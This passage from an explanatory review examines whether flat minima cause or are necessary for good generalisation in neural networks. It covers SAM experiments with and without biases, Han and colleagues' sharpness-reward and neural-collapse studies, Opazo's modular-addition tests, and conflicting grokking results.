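In networks without a bias, low sharpness limits the size of the weights enough to guarantee good generalisation once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than the number of inputs. The proof for networks with batch normalisation requires a special training set and covers solutions close to the flattest. In practice, SAM succeeded without the special training set. The resulting network was easy to interpret because its four largest neurons responded almost entirely to the two relevant inputs.

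Adding a bias lets the network memorise without becoming any sharper. A ReLU neuron with a bias can be active for a single training example and output 0 for all others, because its weights can point towards that example while the bias sets a high threshold. A network with 100 such neurons gives the right answer for the 100 training examples and outputs 0 for everything else. Without a bias, each neuron's boundary must pass through the origin, so the neuron can't isolate one example in this way.

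To see why this memorising network is among the flattest, write x′ for an input with a 1 appended for the bias, h for the outputs of the hidden neurons, and a for the output weights of the neurons that respond. When a network fits the data exactly, the Hessian's trace is twice the average of

‖a‖²‖x′‖² + ‖h‖²

over the training examples. The sum of two squares is at least twice their product, and a and h must combine to give the correct answer of 1 or −1. Each term is therefore at least 2‖x′‖ = 2√31, and the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3.

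The memorising network reaches this minimum, and so does a four-neuron network that computes the right answer for every possible input. One of the four neurons, for example, responds only when the first two inputs are both 1. Because the two networks have exactly the same sharpness, minimising the trace cannot distinguish between them, even though the memorising network is wrong on practically all new inputs.

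In the experiments with a bias, SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. Its test performance started to decline after 4,000 epochs. With simplified LayerNorm, the flattest solutions again include both a memorising network and one that is always right, yet SAM found networks that generalised almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues suspected that SAM might be lowering sharpness just by making the first layer's weights larger, so they limited the size of those weights, and SAM still generalised well. Something other than low sharpness must lead SAM to the good solution in this case, but they do not identify it.

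The experiments show that SAM's success is not enough to prove that flatness causes good generalisation. Because the task is artificial and the networks are tiny, they cannot show how much of SAM's benefit on real images comes from flatness.

### The case that flatness is necessary

Flatness might still be necessary for good generalisation, even if flat networks can generalise badly. Han and colleagues make the most direct case for this. They tracked relative flatness during grokking, and also rewarded sharp solutions during training to see whether generalisation would suffer. The networks still reached almost 100% training accuracy.

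| Network and data | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | Validation accuracy, sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 (sentiment of sentences) | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

When they removed the reward, accuracy returned to about the ordinary level in all four cases. On CIFAR-10, the measured value fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. But at the same point they also raised the learning rate, which they then lowered gradually, and added weight decay, so removing the reward may not account for the whole recovery.

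They ran a similar test on neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to map all examples of one class to nearly the same point in its last hidden layer. Collapse also often accompanies good generalisation. When they discouraged it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not change and relative flatness stayed low. This strengthens their case by showing that interfering with the last layer does not always hurt accuracy. But when they discouraged collapse ten times as strongly, training became unstable and validation accuracy stayed below 60%.

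Two results in their appendix show that a solution can be sharp by their measure and generalise nearly as well as a flat one, which counts against flatness being strictly necessary for good generalisation. When they made the reward for sharpness ten times weaker on CIFAR-10, measured sharpness stayed high, but validation accuracy was just under 78%. With the original reward and a tighter limit on the size of the last layer's weights, the network was still sharp but reached about 75%.

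The reward also changes more than flatness. For each example, their measure is the product of the squared norm of the last layer's weights, the squared norm of the features, and 1 − Σp_c², where p_c is the probability given to class c. The last factor is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Rewarding a high value therefore pushes the network towards uncertain predictions and large weights, either of which could lower accuracy even if sharpness had no effect.

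The same dependence on confidence appears in their proof that neural collapse leads to flatness. After a collapse, the network can keep lowering its training loss by multiplying the last layer's weights by a growing factor λ. Their upper limit on relative flatness then falls roughly in proportion to

λ²·e^(−λM²k/(k−1)),

where k is the number of classes and M the distance of each class's point from the overall centre. With ten classes and M = 1, raising λ from 10 to 20 lowers the limit about 17,000-fold without changing any prediction.

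Opazo tested directly whether a high value of the measure prevents generalisation. In five pairs of networks trained on modular addition, Opazo kept one network's value at about 100 times its partner's by changing only a part of the last layer's weights that doesn't affect predictions. Both networks in each pair began to generalise at the same step. This is evidence against the bound that Han and colleagues used, but not against exact relative flatness.

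The small-dataset results do not refute Han and colleagues' claim either, because their theory requires training examples that represent the true data well, and 60 digits may not. The results on grokking conflict more directly. Han and colleagues' two-layer transformer became flatter as it began to generalise, but Fan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic and found that basin volume shrank steadily throughout, including the long period before test accuracy improved. The two studies used different networks and different measures. Han and colleagues measured curvature in the last layer, while Fan and colleagues measured distances in the space of all the parameters. Computing both measures on the same training runs would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the measures.
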